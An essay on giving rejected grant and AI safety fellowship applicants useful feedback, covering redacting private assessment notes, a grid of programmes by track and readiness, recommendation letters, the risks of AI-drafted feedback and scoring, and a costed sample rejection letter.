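Catherine, who works on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team and advises EA Funds, was once desperate for more feedback on her own applications. In *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback*, she writes that she would still like people to give a bit more feedback, but is less enthusiastic about it than she was before she started deciding on applications herself.

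Most of her suggestions are for applicants. They should say whether they want help with the plan or an opinion on whether they are the right person for it. If they reply to a comment, they should say whether they are asking what it meant, disagreeing with it or appealing against the decision. She finds it easier to answer a general question such as "If you were in my shoes, what would you do?" because she can give a tentative opinion without defending the decision. She is more reluctant to comment when people treat her remarks as her organisation's position, since she then has to check them with colleagues.

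She is also nervous about applicants asking large numbers of people for feedback, because many of them will know little about the field or the applicant. She has seen people encouraged by such comments to pursue projects that suited them poorly, and others discouraged from projects that suited them well. Rejected applicants who can't get reasons from a funder are often told to ask around, so they should probably start with one or two people who know both them and the subject.

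Catherine also writes that several small doubts, none decisive on its own, can add up to a rejection, which makes it hard to give clear feedback. James, a commenter who had worked on very large government grant programmes, thought this explanation was often used to hide poor reasoning. He argued that grantmakers should record what changed their minds anyway, because otherwise they can't trace their mistakes, and asked why they couldn't summarise those records for the applicant. Catherine replied that the notes often need significant work before they can be shared.

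James has a good argument for keeping records, which would help a fund learn even if no applicant saw them. But good records can still be unsuitable for applicants. Suppose a grantmaker writes: "Same problem as the Oslo bid. K says he was slow at his last job. Budget odd but fixable. 2, maybe 3 if Dana joins." A colleague would understand this immediately. Before sending it to the applicant, someone would have to remove the mention of the other bid, hide K's identity, explain the score and find out whether Dana knows about this. They would also have to check that the group rejected the project for the reason in the note, since other reasons may have come up in discussion. The applicant might then get "We had doubts about delivery", which is safe to send but gives him nothing specific to answer.

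Rewriting a note like this might take ten minutes. Grantmakers could save time by adding a box to the assessment form for one sentence that the applicant may read, and filling it in when they decide. The private notes could then stay blunt. Grantmakers might put a polite reason in the box and the real one in the notes, so whoever approves the rejection should compare the two.

James also questioned the fear of over-updating, since nobody had shown how often it happened. Catherine had seen feedback send projects in a direction that was not especially good, but conceded that she had no figures and might be overreacting to a few cases. She thought feedback was most useful when the applicant narrowly missed out and the grantmaker could clearly describe a change that would probably lead to approval. That would exclude near misses that failed because of several small doubts, where naming only one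 would make it look much more important than it was.

### Sorting people instead of projects

AI safety fellowships, which train new researchers, have the same problem on a larger scale. An organiser at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that nearly all told applicants to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. This advice is little help to someone who has already taken those courses, or who wants to do technical research but applied to a programme for communications staff.

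The organiser therefore placed the field's programmes on a grid. One axis is the track: technical research, policy, or general work such as operations. The other is readiness, from things anyone can start this week, through introductory courses and a first supervised project, to competitive full-time fellowships. A rejection letter could then refer a promising policy researcher who had applied for a technical fellowship to policy programmes at a similar level, and a beginner to a programme at an earlier level. The organiser used Claude to help fill in the grid and calls the placements partly "vibes based", so rejected applicants shouldn't assume that finishing a course at one level will get them into a programme at the next.

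ML4Good, which runs introductory programmes, comes closest to using such a system. It has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are overqualified, are in the wrong track or narrowly missed a place. It invites overqualified people to apply as teachers. Writing seven letters takes a while, but after that staff only have to choose one for each rejected applicant.

*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers two letters that anyone may copy, one for near misses and one for people who need much more preparation. The near-miss letter tells recipients that they were among the strongest applicants. The other says that there were many more strong applicants than places and tells the recipient not to "read too much into it". This wording is kind, but someone far below the standard could reasonably conclude that they had almost got in. The letter would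 be more honest if it said that the fellowship expects applicants to have finished an introductory course.

Grantmakers could adapt the grid for projects. The tracks would be the subjects that different funders cover, and the stages of readiness would be an idea, a pilot, and a project ready to expand. "Come back after a $10,000 pilot" is useful advice if somebody funds pilots of that size. This advice doesn't help when the grantmaker doubts the applicant, because a pilot by the wrong person will probably go badly too.

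### A recommendation from the funder that said no

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships write a recommendation letter for any rejected candidate who really impressed them. Its author, a researcher who got into MATS after several other rejections, thought fellowships sounded insincere when they said they were "impressed by your profile". In the letter, the fellowship would name the candidate's main strengths and weaknesses, explain why it had no place for them, and ask other programmes to fast-track their application.

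The applicant can read this letter and decide who else sees it, which is an advantage over private conversations between funders. A grantmaker could write, "We would have funded this project if we had raised another $50,000." The next funder would then know that the rejection was no reason for suspicion.

The researcher admits that these letters take much longer than ordinary rejections and that programmes face a collective-action problem. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write and saves three other programmes ten minutes each, the field saves ten minutes overall, but the programme that wrote it loses 20. The researcher thinks only the largest fellowships could start the practice. Once it was common, not having a letter would reflect badly on an applicant. If the fund in the table wrote to 20 of its 40 near misses before running out of time, the other 20 applicants would look like ordinary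 rejections.

### Letting AI write the letter

A few organisations have begun using AI to turn assessments into feedback. At the University of California, San Francisco, a programme that funds health education projects gets 25 to 30 full proposals a year and gives every team feedback from three reviewers. According to *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* (2026), staff compared AI summaries of the reviewers' comments with their own. They then built software to produce the summaries under fixed headings, such as strengths, weaknesses and budget. Programme leaders edit each summary and planned to log anything the AI had omitted or misread.

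Companies sell AI-drafted feedback as a service. Plinth's *How to Give Better Feedback to Applicants* advertises drafts based on scoring notes, which reviewers edit and approve. The closest public example in AI safety is from the MATS fellowship. The Lisbon organiser reports that a colleague who reached the third round received long, personal feedback on a work test, much of it generated by AI.

The AI could summarise the San Francisco reviewers' written comments, but many grantmakers have much less written down. If a note reads "plan thin, not excited" and the fund asks an AI to turn it into 200 words of helpful feedback, almost all of the text will come from the application or from general advice. The applicant may then spend months fixing a fault that nobody at the fund had noticed. Australian researchers who suspected assessors of using ChatGPT described a milder version of this problem,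 complaining of a "generic regurgitation" of their own proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant assessors accused of using ChatGPT to write feedback*.

AI can also criticise a proposal without any notes. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that made over a thousand pairwise comparisons among more than 70 short proposals and explained each result. It took two days and cost about $200, or less than $3 a proposal. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it identified the projects that eventually got money as well as the funder's generalist reviewers did. Staff used the system's reports to help them decide. Applicants who received these reports would learn why the AI ranked their proposals where it did, which may not be why people rejected them.

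Other evidence on AI scoring is less encouraging. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six openly available models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, whose scores had a correlation of 0.24 with one another. Its correlation with panel members was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the members themselves. These were small models, and the best models of 2026 would probably do better. But applicants can now get even an excellent AI critique for themselves before they apply, whereas only the fund can tell them why it rejected them. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA* presents one AI tool, Graev, which comments on drafts and is meant especially for first-time applicants from poorer countries.

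Positive AI feedback can also mislead applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers its summer 2026 round, in which about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. An AI recommended whether each applicant should advance with particular mentors. It made 8,340 "advance" recommendations for people who went on to apply to the mentor in question, and the mentor ranked the applicant in only 3% of those cases. Mentors rank only about 5 to 15 people each, so most of these recommendations could not have led to a ranking. If MATS had passed them on as feedback, thousands would have wrongly suggested that an applicant had come close.

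Confidential information can leak in two ways. The first is that the AI company may see it. NIH banned reviewers in 2023 from putting applications or critiques into online AI tools for this reason, according to Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*. A secure system largely solves this, but the AI may still include confidential information in the letter. For example, if the note quotes a former manager, the applicant might guess who complained from the phrase "some concern about reliability in a previous role". The fund can avoid this by giving the AI only the sentence that a grantmaker has already cleared for the applicant.

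Detailed AI feedback would also make it easier to tailor applications to the assessor. *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, in Times Higher Education, quotes a researcher who fears that when AI both writes and reviews proposals, the system will measure only how well the AI can imitate what funders rewarded before. An applicant could have a language model revise a proposal after each round of comments until the objections stopped, which would improve the document without giving the fund any new evidence about the project.

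Funds that use AI only to word their feedback should say so, because applicants may otherwise suspect that AI made the decision. CRANE, a British research network, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call and had to promise a new review after academics objected, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

### A sample rejection

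A fund can give applicants the most useful facts without using AI or writing a critique. The following letter is for an invented project at the fund in the table.

> Dear Mara, we have decided not to fund Second Look, your plan to test whether AI agents report their own mistakes. Your proposal reached full assessment, and two of us read all of it. We ranked it in the top third of the 323 proposals we turned down. We think the question matters and that your team could do the work, but we turned it down mainly because we doubt that this method would answer the question. You can apply again if you change the method. We would probably reject the same plan again, though another funder might reasonably disagree. You may show this letter to anyone. If we have misunderstood a fact, you are welcome to tell us in a sentence or two. We will read your reply but may not be able to answer it.

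The software would fill in the names, the stage and the rank band, though the fund would have to score every proposal to produce the rank band. Every applicant given the label "plan" would receive the same explanation of it. The grantmaker's part might take three and a half minutes.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reread the note and choose the reason | 1 |
| Decide whether to invite another application | 0.5 |
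| Check the letter against the note | 1.5 |
| Read replies, averaged over all letters | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 |

Sending such letters to the 172 applicants who failed at full assessment would take about ten hours. The 59 rejected mainly because of concerns about the applicant would need more careful wording, and five extra minutes each would add about five hours. Agreeing on the labels and templates might take a day, but only once. The 151 people who failed at screening could receive an automatic message giving the stage and the label.

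If a grantmaker's time is worth $5,000 an hour, as in the earlier estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund, spending three and a half minutes on a letter costs about $290. If an improved project receives $43,000 and is worth 1.5 times the funding bar, the basic letters are worth sending as long as they lead two or three of the 172 recipients to improve their projects that much.

Mara could still misread her feedback. The top third of the rejections runs from 78th place to about 185th, so she may have narrowly missed funding or been far from getting it. A narrower band would tell her more, but reviewers' scores are probably too imprecise to support one. If the grantmakers had several small doubts and no main one, she would respond to the label "plan" by fixing something that mattered only a little, so the fund also needs a label for "several smaller doubts".

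The worst mistake would be to give "plan" as the reason because it is easier to say than "we were not confident in you". Mara would redesign the study, apply again and be rejected for the same undisclosed reason. A grantmaker who can't give the real reason should send only the stage and the rank, leaving out that paragraph's last two sentences and the invitation to change the method.
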